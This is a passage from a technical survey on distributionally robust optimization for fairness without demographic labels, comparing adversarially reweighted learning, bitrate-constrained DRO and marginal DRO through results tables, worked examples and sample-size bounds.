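Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on classifiers that fail on a group, or compare it with P-DRO or RP-DRO. Using it on such classifiers would require a generator that produces labelled examples, and a wrong label on a generated image would mislead the classifier directly. P-DRO uses importance weights to avoid this problem.

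## The case for an adversary limited to simple functions

The adversary in RP-DRO can be as large as the classifier, and Michel and colleagues rely on a penalty and a short training schedule to stop it from weighting each example separately. Another option is to limit the adversary to functions too simple to do this, such as linear functions of the data. The argument is that the groups that matter share a feature that a simple function can detect, such as a land background behind a waterbird. Wrong labels are scattered over the data, so picking them out should require something closer to memorizing individual examples.

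### Groups that a function can mark

In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) study the same problem as Hashimoto and colleagues, fairness without demographic data. They expect the recorded features and labels to correlate with the unrecorded groups, as postcode does with race. In their illustration, points in a plane have one of two colours, which the classifier isn't given. Its errors still cluster in one corner, among points with a positive label. An adversary given only positions and labels can find that corner, whereas errors from random label noise would be spread over the whole plane.

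They make this precise with a family $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that return 0 or 1. A group $S$ is *computationally identifiable* if some $f\in\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

$$f(x,y)=1\iff (x,y)\in S$$

Which groups are identifiable depends on $\mathcal{F}$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function, every set of examples is identifiable, including any list of mislabelled ones. If it contains only linear functions with a threshold, a group is identifiable only when a flat boundary separates it from the other examples.

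The idea comes from *Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018). A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. Multicalibration requires this for every subpopulation that a specified class of computations can identify, even if the subpopulations overlap. This matters in medicine, where systems that predict which patients are at high risk have had different calibration errors for different races, which can lead to unequal access to care (*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, 2024). Lahoti and colleagues keep the limited class of computations but use it to look for regions of high loss.

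### Adversarially reweighted learning

Their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), trains a classifier and an adversary in alternation. The adversary $f_\psi(x,y)$ ends in a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so its output is a soft version of the yes-or-no answer in the definition. With $n$ training examples, the weight of example $i$ is

$$\lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f_\psi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f_\psi(x_j,y_j)}$$

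The 1 in front keeps every example in the training loss. Without it, the adversary could push an example's weight to zero.

These weights average 2, so one has to halve them to compare them with the weight functions used so far. The weighted loss then becomes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\frac12\cdot\frac{\sum_i f_\psi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i f_\psi(x_i,y_i)}$$

Half of ARL's objective is the ordinary average loss, and the other half is the average loss in the region the adversary marks. If the adversary marked exactly the 56 waterbirds on land, each would have a weight of about 43.3 and every other image a weight of 0.5. ARL is therefore always partly ERM, which probably helps its average performance. It has no divergence bound, and apart from the minimum of 0.5, only the form of the adversary limits the weights.

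Lahoti and colleagues used a classifier with two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. Any differentiable model could serve as the adversary, but a linear one worked best on their small datasets. They warn that a more expressive adversary can overfit to outliers. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer asked whether this was why the linear adversary worked best, and suggested plotting the regions that larger adversaries pick out. The published paper includes neither these plots nor results for larger adversaries, so the claim that a simpler adversary works better rests on a remark about tuning, without a reported experiment.

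### Results on three tables of data

In the experiments, models predicted high income in Adult (40,701 census records), passing the bar exam in LSAC (27,479 law students) and re-arrest within two years in COMPAS (7,215 criminal defendants). The experiments grouped people by race, by sex and by both together, and measured performance by AUC. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. All settings were chosen by overall AUC, without group labels. "Tuned DRO" is the chi-squared method of Hashimoto and colleagues with its extra setting chosen the same way.

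| Dataset and group | ERM | Tuned DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, lowest group | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Adult, smallest group | 0.875 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| LSAC, lowest group | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| LSAC, smallest group | 0.824 | 0.729 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS, lowest group | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |
| COMPAS, smallest group | 0.774 | 0.704 | 0.785 |

ARL did better than DRO in every row and better than ERM in all but one. The gain for the lowest group on Adult is smaller than it looks. The ERM figure of 0.867 seems to be an average of the lowest value in each run. The lowest group average under ERM was 0.875, for Black women, a small group whose results varied a lot between runs. Under ARL their average rose to 0.942, and the lowest group was then white men, at 0.881 compared with 0.879 under ERM.

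The comparison with DRO may also be unfair to DRO. With a small enough budget, DRO is close to ERM, so tuning for overall AUC should have brought its score near ERM's. On LSAC, however, DRO's overall AUC was 0.709 and ERM's was 0.813. Either the search left out small enough budgets or the training went badly.

On COMPAS, the lowest-scoring group did slightly worse under ARL than under ERM. Lahoti and colleagues explain this partly by how hard the groups are to identify. A linear model that predicted race from the features and the label was right 61% of the time on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC. They also suspect that the labels are noisy, since police records of re-arrest are an imperfect measure of reoffending.

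The accuracies don't support the explanation very well. They are reported without the accuracy of always guessing the most common group, which is 90% in a dataset that is 90% white. Sex was also easier to predict on COMPAS (78%) than on LSAC (58%), where ARL did help. One reviewer found it surprising and worrying that race should be unidentifiable in criminal justice data, and asked how anyone would know in advance whether the identifiable groups include the ones they care about. The NeurIPS meta-review called a clear explanation of the COMPAS result critically important. The final version adds only that the demographic signals in the data are probably too weak to predict the groups well.

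### How much of the gain comes from the label

ARL's weights on Adult fell into two clusters, at about 2 and 0.5 after halving. For the weights to average 1, roughly a third of the data must have been in the upper cluster. That cluster included misclassified people, as intended, but also everybody with a high income (23% of the data), even those the classifier already got right. The adversary had therefore mostly found the rarer label. Lahoti and colleagues call the extra weight on people with high incomes a useful side effect, because it corrects the imbalance between the classes.

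Variants that gave the adversary different inputs help to separate the two effects. For the smallest group on Adult, AUC was 0.875 with ERM and 0.879 with an adversary that saw race and sex but not the label. Adding the label raised it to 0.907, and then replacing race and sex with the ordinary features raised it to 0.942. Fixed weights show the same pattern. Weighting each example by the rarity of its group gave 0.883, and weighting by the rarity of its group and label together gave 0.932. Group information alone raised AUC by less than one point, and most of the improvement needed the label. A run that reweighted by label alone would show how much an adversary adds, but the paper doesn't include one.

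### Measuring simplicity in bits

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* replaces the fixed family $\mathcal{F}$ with a budget for complexity. One chooses a prior $\pi$ over weight functions before seeing the data, with more probability on functions that one considers simple. The adversary then picks its own distribution $\delta$ over weight functions and uses their average, provided that $\delta$ stays close to the prior:

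$$\mathcal{W}(\gamma)=\{\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\delta}[w]\;:\;\mathrm{KL}(\delta\,\|\,\pi)\le\gamma\,\}$$

The KL divergence in non-parametric DRO limits how far the weights move the data, while this one limits how much information it takes to describe the weights. Suppose the prior is spread evenly over 1,024 functions, one of which marks land backgrounds. Choosing that function alone gives a KL divergence of $\log 1024\approx6.9$ nats, or 10 bits. With a limit of 3 bits, the adversary can narrow the choice only to 128 functions and has to use their average. Naming an arbitrary tenth of the 4,795 Waterbirds images takes about 2,200 bits.

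BR-DRO assumes that the shift after deployment changes only the proportions of some groups, and that a function within a small complexity budget can identify each of these groups. This fits well with the tendency of networks to learn simple features. If a network fails because it relies on an image's background, the background separates the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong, so the errors are as easy to describe as the background. In simplified settings, the paper's theorems relate the budget to the error in estimating the worst case from limited data.

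However, "simple" has meaning only relative to the prior. Whether an image has a land background is a complicated function of its pixels, but possibly a very simple function of the features in a pre-trained network. Anyone who chooses the prior or the features is therefore judging which groups can count, though much less precisely than by listing them.

### Two practical adversaries

In practice the adversary receives the output of the classifier's last hidden layer, which I will write as $z$ in the formulas below, and the label. It returns a weight $w_\psi(z,y)$ between 0 and 1 and maximises

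$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\ell_\theta(x,y)-t)\,w_\psi(z,y)\big]-\beta\,C(\psi)$$

where $C$ measures complexity and $\beta$ sets the strength of the limit. Without the second term, the best weight would be 1 wherever the loss is above the threshold $t$ and 0 elsewhere, which is the selection that CVaR makes. BR-DRO's developers set the threshold to mark the worst 5% or 10% of examples, depending on the dataset.

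One version of the adversary is a linear layer followed by a sigmoid, with $C(\psi)=\|\psi\|^2$. The paper derives this penalty from the definition. If the prior is proportional to $e^{-\|\psi\|^2}$ and $\delta$ has the same shape but is centred on the adversary's parameters, the KL divergence between them is $\|\psi\|^2$ up to a constant. A small norm makes the weights change slowly as the features change. With a norm of 1, the linear layer's outputs for two images whose features lie 0.5 apart differ by at most 0.5, so if one image has a weight of 0.50, the other has a weight of at most 0.62.

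The other version is a *variational information bottleneck*. A small network turns the features into the mean and variance of a normal distribution, draws a random code from it, and computes the weight from the code. The penalty is the KL divergence between this distribution and a standard normal. If the penalty is zero, the code is noise that doesn't depend on the image. A code with variance 1 and a mean of $+1$ for land and $-1$ for water has a penalty of 0.5 per image, and its sign is wrong 16% of the time. Moving the means to $\pm2$ raises the penalty to 2 per image and lowers the error rate to 2%.

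The bottleneck matches the definition less closely than the norm penalty does. It limits the information that passes about each image, while the definition limits the description of the whole function. Membership in an arbitrary list is at most one bit of information about an image, however long the list is, so in principle the bottleneck would let it through. The small network in front of the bottleneck has to prevent this.

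Both versions use a separate function for each label, which matters on data like Waterbirds. A single linear function adds one contribution from the background and one from the label. Its scores for the two rare groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, therefore add up to the same total as its scores for the two common groups, so it can't rank both rare groups above both common ones. With one function per label, the adversary can score land backgrounds higher among waterbirds and water backgrounds higher among landbirds.

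### Wrong labels can have a short description

An adversary limited to simple functions cannot single out mislabelled examples if it sees only the input $x$. If a random tenth of the labels are wrong, about a tenth will be wrong in any region of inputs the adversary upweights. But both ARL and BR-DRO also give the adversary the label, and ARL's results on Adult show how much its performance drops when the adversary doesn't see the label.

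Label errors may be easy to describe once the adversary has the label. Suppose the features separate waterbirds from landbirds perfectly. Then the images labelled "waterbird" that look like landbirds are exactly the mislabelled landbirds. A linear function of the features can mark them, because the classifier itself uses only a linear function of the features to separate the two classes. The 2,200 bits were needed to specify an arbitrary list, and "images whose label disagrees with their appearance" is a much shorter description.

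Even the function we want the adversary to find would select many mislabelled images. Waterbirds has about 3,500 images of landbirds on land and 56 of waterbirds on land. If a random tenth of all labels were wrong, about 350 of these landbirds and 50 of these waterbirds would be labelled "waterbird". A function that selects images with land backgrounds among those labelled "waterbird" would then select about 400 images, seven out of eight of them mislabelled.

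An experiment by Lahoti and colleagues partly supports this. They flipped random labels in Adult and measured AUC for women, with DRO set to protect any group of at least 20%. ARL and DRO did about equally well with up to 20% wrong labels, and DRO fell far behind only above that level. If the linear adversary had been unable to find wrong labels, ARL would probably have had an advantage at lower levels too. BR-DRO held up better than free weights in its own tests with wrong labels, so a limit can reduce the problem, but the reduction seems to depend on the strength of the limit and not on any general rule that noise is complicated.

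### Groups with a faint trace, and groups nobody asked for

Lahoti and colleagues accept that ARL promises nothing for a group that leaves no signal in the features and labels. One can say more precisely what such a group stands to lose. The loss depends only on $x$ and $y$, so for any hidden group $S$

$$L_S(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_p\,\frac{P(S\mid x,y)}{P(S)}\,\ell_\theta(x,y)$$

The group's loss is thus a weighted average of the loss over all examples, with each example weighted in proportion to its probability of belonging to the group. If half the people belong to the group and this probability always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the weights lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and the group's loss is within 20% of the average. If the examples don't help predict membership at all, every weight is 1 and the group's loss equals the average.

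This makes the objection weaker for large groups, and it may be partly why ARL changed so little on COMPAS (AUC is not an average loss, so the formula applies only loosely there). For small groups, a weak signal of membership can matter a great deal. If 1% of people belong to a group, but 5% do in some region, that region needs a weight of 5, although guessing "not a member" is still right 95% of the time there. Accuracy at predicting the group is therefore a poor test of whether an adversary can protect it, because the adversary has to represent the likelihood of membership.

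A harder case is a group whose inputs look like everyone else's but whose correct labels differ. Its members have a high loss, and the adversary cannot distinguish them from labelling errors. The model cannot distinguish them from other people either, so reweighting can reduce errors on the group only by increasing errors on others. Reducing both requires a new input feature that identifies the group.

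BR-DRO further restricts the adversary by using the classifier's features. If two images have the same label and the same last-layer features, they must have the same weight. They also have the same loss, so the adversary still measures the current loss correctly. But it can't direct training towards one of the two, and the earlier layers get no extra training signal to learn the difference. How much this matters depends on what the network has already learned. The BR-DRO paper cites work in which retraining only the last layer was enough to make a network robust, which suggests that the features of large pre-trained networks often contain what is needed. There is less reason to expect this of a small network trained from scratch on a few thousand records.

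A simple function may also mark a group that nobody wants to protect. Blurred photographs and very short comments are easy to describe and may have a high loss because they are hard for any model. The adversary will keep its weight on them, just as a group adversary does with a group that no model can predict well, but here nobody has reviewed the groups beforehand. The strength of the limit must also be chosen, and BR-DRO's main results relied on group-labelled validation data to choose it. ARL was tuned without group labels, which is a fairer test of the idea.

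Even a group that people care about may not get the outcome they want for it. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reports that improving the worst case does not necessarily reduce the gaps between groups, although some studies found that it did. Lahoti and colleagues also found that narrowing gaps does not necessarily improve the worst case. On Adult, a method that penalises differences in false-positive rates narrowed those differences, but its lowest group AUC was 0.835, below those of both ARL and ERM.

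### Smoothing the weights, and later comparisons

In *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2024) keep ARL's game but smooth the weights differently. They connect each example to its nearest neighbours and compute its weight from the whole neighbourhood. With plain averaging over an example and three neighbours, an isolated weight of 8 among weights of 1 would fall to 2.75, while four examples that are each other's neighbours and all have weights of 8 would keep them. They measure closeness using the last-layer features multiplied by the size of the prediction error, which is the gradient of the last layer without its sign.

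This choice may undo part of the smoothing. Two examples are neighbours if their features and their errors are both similar, so the neighbours of a mislabelled example with a large error will tend to have large errors too. With enough noise, many of them will also be mislabelled.

Luo and colleagues included ARL and the chi-squared method in their tests. On COMPAS, the AUC of the worst group was 41.1% for ERM, 44.2% for DRO, 44.3% for ARL and 44.9% for the new method. On a set of 114,321 insurance claims, the figures were 48.3%, 49.1%, 48.9% and 50.3%. ARL no longer clearly beats DRO on either dataset. But an AUC of 50% is equivalent to guessing, so all these models were about as bad as guessing or worse for their worst group, and small differences between them mean little. The insurance data is anonymised, and Luo and colleagues used a statistical test to pick four unnamed columns as the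 protected attributes, so nobody knows who the groups are. In their test with 10% wrong labels, they treated the wrong labels as correct when scoring the models, which penalises a model for ignoring the noise.

*Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (2024) also reports similar results for ARL and DRO. In one of its comparisons, ARL's accuracy was 78.9% and DRO's was 77.1%, and they differed by less than half a point on two measures of the gap between groups. The paper acknowledges that neither method aims to reduce such gaps. These comparisons don't refute the original one, because they use different measures and partly different data, but they don't support the idea that a simple adversary reliably beats free weights on tabular data.

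Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe their method as an instance of ARL, but they don't limit the adversary to simple functions. Their adversary selects the examples with the highest losses in each batch, as CVaR does. They train several networks, each on a different fraction of the batch, from the half with the highest losses to the whole batch, and measure uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. For that purpose, it may not matter much whether the selected examples form a group.

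## What each adversary can express, and what that costs in data

An adversary can weight some examples more than others only if it can distinguish them. Group weights, free weights and learned weights differ mainly in which examples must share a weight, so they can be ordered on that basis.

### One formula for several adversaries

Suppose the adversary computes each weight from a description $s$ of the example, such as its group, its input or the complete example. It may use any function of this description, and it pays a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. Let $\bar\ell(s)$ be the average loss of all examples with the description $s$. Since these examples share a weight,

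$$\mathbb{E}_p\,r\,\ell=\mathbb{E}_p\,r\,\bar\ell(s)$$

This is the free-weight problem with average losses in place of individual ones, so the solution has the same form as before:

$$r^*=\frac{e^{\bar\ell(s)/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_p\,e^{\bar\ell(s)/\tau}}$$

If all examples have the same description, every weight is 1 and training is ERM. If each example has its own description, the formula gives the free KL weights. If the description is the input $x$, the adversary can produce only covariate shifts. And if it is the group, each group's share of the weight becomes

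$$q_g\ \propto\ p_g\,e^{L_g/\tau}$$

RP-DRO is therefore a form of group DRO with a KL penalty when its adversary receives only the group indicator and trains to its optimum. As $\tau$ falls to zero, all the weight moves to the worst group.

The factor $p_g$ appears because the penalty measures distance from the training distribution. This factor puts small groups at a disadvantage. Cao and colleagues remove it by measuring distance from equal group weights. Suppose a minority has 15% of the data and a loss of 1.0, the majority has a loss of 0.27, and the penalty strength is 1. The minority then gets 27% of the weight when distance is measured from the training distribution, and 67% when it is measured from equal weights.

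The penalised worst case equals $\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p\,e^{\bar\ell(s)/\tau}$. Averaging losses before taking the exponential cannot raise this value, so an adversary with a finer description is at least as strong as one with a coarser one.

The order is only partial, however. The groups in Waterbirds depend on the label, so group weights and an adversary restricted to inputs can each produce shifts that the other cannot. The CVaR set contains every distribution available to group DRO, along with many others, only when $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share.

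Adversaries limited to simple functions need a further restriction. A linear adversary may receive a detailed description but can use only linear functions of it, so the formula gives an upper limit on its strength. The sets $\mathcal{W}(\gamma)$ in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* are nested by construction, so each larger budget keeps all the weight functions of the smaller ones and adds more. At $\gamma=0$, the adversary must use the average weight function under the prior.

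### One batch under different adversaries

In an example batch of 20, sixteen are correctly labelled majority examples with a loss of 0.1 each, one is a mislabelled majority example with a loss of 3, and three are minority examples with a loss of 1 each. The average loss is 0.38. The parametric adversary in the table receives only a feature that marks the minority. Each adversary reaches its optimum for these losses.

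| Adversary | Weight on the mislabelled example | Weight on the minority | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO at its maximum | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 25% | 75% | 1.50 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 100% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Free KL weights, penalty 1 | 44% | 18% | 1.53 |
| Free KL weights, penalty 0.25 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 3.00 |
| Parametric, penalty 1 | 4% | 27% | 0.47 |
| Parametric, penalty 0.25 | 1.4% | 77% | 0.83 |
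| Parametric, minority feature hidden | 5% | 15% | 0.38 |

Lowering the penalty has opposite effects on the two kinds of KL adversary. With free weights, weight shifts from the minority to the mislabelled example, whose loss is three times as high. The parametric adversary shifts weight towards the minority, because it must give the mislabelled example the same weight as the sixteen correct examples around it, and their average loss is only 0.27.

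CVaR does well at 20% because the four worst examples happen to be the mislabelled one and the whole minority. Nobody would know the right fraction in advance, and at 5% CVaR puts all its weight on the mislabelled example.

In the last row, the adversary no longer receives the minority feature, so it gives every example the same weight and training reverts to ERM whatever the penalty. The restriction that stopped the adversary from upweighting the example with the wrong label now also stops it from upweighting the minority.

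The parametric adversary's good results also depend on what it cannot distinguish. If it could recognise three kinds of example (correct majority, mislabelled majority and minority), it would produce exactly the free weights in the table with only two free numbers, because losses within each kind are equal. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of how safe an adversary is from label noise.

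Group weights are also vulnerable to label errors. If the wrong label were on one of the three minority examples, group DRO could give that example as much as a third of all the weight. The table describes only the moment before the model responds to the weights, so experiments with trained models are needed to determine how much of this happens in practice.

### Group weights: the smallest group sets the error

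So far we have assumed that the losses are known. In training, the adversary has only a finite sample, but the guarantee is about the population that the sample came from. The *estimation error* is the gap between the worst case in the sample and the worst case in the population.

For group DRO and a fixed model, this error is at most the largest error for any one group. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded numbers, bounds it for $m$ groups and losses between 0 and $M$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every group's estimated loss is within

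$$M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{2n_{\min}}}$$

of its true loss, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. With four groups, 56 examples in the smallest and $\delta=0.1$, a group's error rate could be off by 20 percentage points. With the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, the figure is 4 points.

The examples must be drawn independently from their groups, and the model must be fixed before anyone looks at them, so the bound suits a held-out set. Choosing among many models takes more data. For the single neuron that Cao and colleagues study, about $d/\epsilon^2$ examples from each of $K$ groups are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the input dimension and $\epsilon$ is the additional error. The total of $Kd/\epsilon^2$ matches the best possible rate for convex group DRO. Their theorem assumes that inputs far from the centre are exponentially rare and that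 the inputs vary enough in every direction.

These counts assume that one can sample from each group as often as necessary. If a group makes up 1.2% of the population and nobody can look for its members directly, one has to collect about 86 examples to get one more from that group.

### Free weights: rare losses set the error

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the corresponding result for free weights. They use a family of divergences with an exponent $k>1$:

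$$\varphi_k(r)=\frac{r^k-kr+k-1}{k(k-1)}$$

At $k=2$ this is the chi-squared divergence, and as $k$ falls to 1 it approaches the KL divergence. A larger $k$ makes very large weights more expensive. Let $k_*=k/(k-1)$ and $c=(1+k(k-1)\kappa)^{1/k}$, where $\kappa$ is the adversary's budget. For a fixed model, losses between 0 and $M$, and $n$ independent examples with $n\ge\max(k,3)$, the estimation error is at most

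$$10\,M\,c^2\max\Big(\frac{c}{c-1},2\Big)\Big(\frac1k+\sqrt{t+2\log n}\Big)\,n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)}$$

with probability at least $1-2e^{-t}$.

The budget corresponds to a group size. If it is just large enough for the adversary to spread all the weight evenly over any fraction $\alpha$ of the data, then $c=\alpha^{-1/k_*}$. For the chi-squared divergence, the bound is then of order $M/(\alpha\sqrt n)$ apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the protected fraction doubles the bound. For $k=1.5$ the error shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$, and for $k=1.25$ as $n^{-1/5}$. Halving the bound takes roughly four times the data for chi-squared, eight times for $k=1.5$ and 32 times for $k=1.25$. The theorem does not cover the KL divergence.

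The slow rates come from rare, large losses. Suppose a model has a loss of $M$ on one example in 10,000 and zero on the rest, so its average loss is $0.0001M$. Suppose also that four adversaries each have a budget just large enough to spread all the weight evenly over any tenth of the data. The worst-case loss is $0.001M$ under CVaR, about $0.03M$ under the chi-squared bound, $0.08M$ at $k=1.5$ and $0.32M$ under the KL bound. But 37% of samples of 10,000 examples contain no such loss, and in these every adversary's estimate is zero. So when a KL adversary has free weights, an event missing from the data can raise the worst-case loss to about a third of the largest possible loss. RP-DRO also uses a KL penalty, so the form of its network has to prevent this.

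Duchi and Namkoong use a rare loss of this kind to prove that no method can improve on the dependence on $n$ for every distribution, except by logarithmic factors. The dependence on $\alpha$ is less settled. For the chi-squared divergence, their lower bound grows only as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, so the upper bound may overstate how much data is needed to protect small fractions. These rates also describe unfavourable distributions. When the worst-case loss varies smoothly with the parameters, the error in the learned parameters shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$.

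The constants are too large for the bound to be of much use as a certificate. For a model fixed in advance, with a chi-squared budget for a tenth of the data and 90% confidence, the bound exceeds $10M$ at 10,000 examples, although no loss can exceed $M$. It falls below $M$ only at about 1.5 million examples. For a class of models with $d$ parameters, whose losses change smoothly with those parameters, the constant is six times as large and a term of order $d\log n$ appears under the square root.

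That extension requires a finite set of models that approximates every model in the class to within a small error at every possible input. Some simple classes have no such set. For example, any two different classifiers that answer "yes" inside an interval of the real line disagree somewhere, and their 0-1 losses differ by 1 there, so no finite set can approximate them all. *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) avoids this requirement by measuring how well a class can match random signs attached to the training examples. It assumes bounded inputs and losses and obtains an error of order $n^{-1/(2k_*)}$.

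For the chi-squared divergence, the bound shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times the data instead of four. The theorem covers more function classes, but at this slower rate. The worked examples (linear classifiers, Gaussian kernels and networks with one hidden layer) go back to finite approximations that hold at every input, so they don't show what the new method achieves where the old one fails. In the network example, the complexity term grows with the number of hidden units to the power 1.5, so the bound gives little assurance for wide networks.

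### Simple adversaries: the bitrate in the bound

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* bounds the error for a CVaR adversary that is also limited to $\mathcal{W}(\gamma)$. The loss must lie between 0 and $M$ and change by at most a factor $\Lambda$ with the prediction, the model must have $d$ parameters from a convex set, and the prior over weight functions must not depend on the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned model's worst-case loss within the set exceeds the best possible one by at most a constant times

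$$\frac{M}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma+\log(1/\delta)+(d+1)\log(\Lambda^2n/\gamma)+\log n}{2n-1}}$$

The paper concludes that a smaller bitrate $\gamma$ gives a smaller error. This is plausible when the model is small compared with the adversary, but for typical networks the model's complexity accounts for most of the expression. With the 4,795 Waterbirds images, 2,000 trained parameters, $\Lambda=1$ and $\gamma=7$, the model's term is about 13,000 and the bitrate adds 7.

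As printed, the expression even falls as $\gamma$ rises, as long as $\gamma$ is below $d+1$, because $\gamma$ also appears in the denominator inside the logarithm. This is presumably a side effect of the proof and no reason to use a complicated adversary, but it means one cannot choose $\gamma$ by minimising the bound. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to the practical version of the method, where the prior covers functions of the classifier's features, which depend on the data.

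Each of these bounds concerns the worst case within the adversary's own set, so a bound may be tighter only because it guarantees less. ERM is the extreme case. Suppose the population has the same distribution as the batch of 20. With 10,000 examples, a fixed model's average loss of 0.38 would have a standard error of only about 0.007, but we couldn't tell from this precise estimate that the minority's loss is 1. A smaller bitrate has the same drawback if the adversary's set no longer contains the group that matters. A fair comparison of two methods would have to bound the loss on the same group under both.

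### Pessimism as excess risk

Minimising a precise estimate of the worst case can also produce a bad model. If the adversary can still single out mislabelled examples despite its limit, the model will memorise noise. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* therefore studies a second quantity, the *excess risk*, which it also calls pessimism. This is the largest gap, over all weight functions in the set, between the learned model's weighted loss and that of the best model for those weights.

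In an example from Duchi and Namkoong, several groups have different means and the same normally distributed noise, and the model must make a single prediction for everyone under squared error. As $\alpha$ falls to zero, the CVaR solution approaches the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the group means, which is also the group DRO solution. Free weights can therefore find this solution without group labels, but the estimation bound grows without limit as $\alpha$ falls.

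If 90% of people are in a group with mean 0 and 10% are in a group with mean 10, then under squared error ERM gives 1 and the robust solution is 5. If everyone belonged to the small group, the best estimate would be 10, so the excess risk would be 81 for ERM and 25 for the robust solution. If everyone belonged to the large group, the excess risks would be 1 and 25. The largest excess risk over all mixtures of the groups is therefore 81 for ERM and 25 for the robust solution.

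If the set contains only the original 90–10 mixture, ERM's excess risk is zero and the robust solution's is 16. Whether the robust solution is too pessimistic depends on which mixtures are likely to occur. A smaller set can reduce the excess risk just by leaving out cases.

The paper bounds the excess risk in two special settings. In one, the adversary's functions come from a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, a collection of functions with a norm that measures how much they vary. If the functions have norm at most $B$, with $B\le1$, and the space is simple enough, the excess risk is of order $B$, and the estimation error shrinks almost as fast as $1/n$.

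The other setting has a convex loss and an algorithm that averages the two players' moves over $T$ rounds. The adversary's class has a VC dimension of order $\gamma$, where the VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The averages approach the equilibrium at a rate of $\sqrt{\gamma\log n/T}$, so a simpler adversary speeds up training. The excess risk has a bound of order

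$$\frac{M}{\alpha}\Big(1-\frac1{n^\gamma}\Big)$$

With 10,000 examples, the bracket is 0.09 at $\gamma=0.01$ but 0.9999 at $\gamma=1$. Since a VC dimension is a whole number, the bound is nearly uninformative for most adversaries one would use, unless the hidden constants are unusually favourable.

### Marginal DRO: worst inputs instead of worst examples

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, restrict the adversary to covariate shifts. They call this *marginal DRO*, because only the marginal distribution of the inputs can change. In the formula at the start of this section, it corresponds to a description that consists of $x$ alone, with a CVaR cap in place of the KL penalty. The worst case is

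$$\min_t\Big\{t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\max\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]-t,\,0\big)\Big\}$$

This is CVaR applied to the expected loss at each input. An input counts as hard only if its loss is high on average over the labels it could have received, so a single unlucky label doesn't make it hard. The worst-case loss is never higher than under ordinary CVaR. One can also narrow the description of each input. For instance, if only the mix of countries is likely to change, one can describe a photograph by just the country where it was taken.

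In a toy regression problem, 15% of the inputs lie between $-1$ and 0, and their label is exactly $|x|$. The other 85% lie between 0 and 1, and their label is $x$ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The model is a straight line through the origin, and the loss is the absolute error. ERM fits a slope of about 1, with an average loss of 1 on the negative inputs and 0.80 on the positive inputs.

At this slope, a CVaR adversary with $\alpha=0.15$ takes about three quarters of its worst examples from the right, where the noise happened to be large, and its worst-case loss is about 1.9. The marginal adversary puts about 60% of its weight on the left, on inputs below $-0.4$, and its worst-case loss is about 1.16, much closer to the left group's true loss of 1. No line can remove the noise on the right, so much of the training against the CVaR adversary goes toward unavoidable errors.

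The expected loss at an input is hard to estimate because most datasets contain each input only once, with one label. Repeated labels would solve the problem. With $n$ inputs and $m$ labels for each, the estimation error for bounded losses is of order $M/(\alpha\sqrt{\min(m,n)})$. Such data exist for some tasks. For example, Duchi and colleagues use a dataset in which 13 people rated the similarity of each pair of words. Repeated labels can't be collected for predictions about a defendant's future, because each defendant has only one observable outcome.

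Without repeated labels, restricting the adversary to functions of $x$ achieves nothing by itself. If every training input is different, the adversary can still give each one its own weight. Duchi and colleagues therefore require smooth weights, so that similar inputs get similar weights. In one version, the unnormalised weight $h$ lies between 0 and 1 and satisfies

$$|h(x)-h(x')|\le\Lambda\,\|x-x'\|$$

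If $\Lambda=0$, all weights are equal and training is ERM. As $\Lambda$ grows without limit, the method becomes ordinary DRO with free weights.

Suppose that in the batch of 20, all sixteen correct majority examples lie within 0.1 of the mislabelled one, and the minority lies more than 1 away from all of them. With $\Lambda=1$ and the threshold $t$ held at 0.5, the adversary gains 2.5 per unit of weight on the mislabelled example and loses 0.4 per unit on each correct one. Its best choice is a weight of 1 for each minority example, 0.1 for the mislabelled one and 0 for the rest, so the minority has 97% of the weight after normalisation. Smoothness protects against label noise only where the data are dense enough. With six or fewer correct examples nearby, the adversary would do better to give the mislabelled one its full weight and its neighbours 0.9 each.

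In many dimensions the data rarely are. The main theorem of Duchi and colleagues assumes bounded inputs, labels and losses, and an expected loss that changes smoothly with the input. For $d>1$ input features, the error is of order

$$n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)}$$

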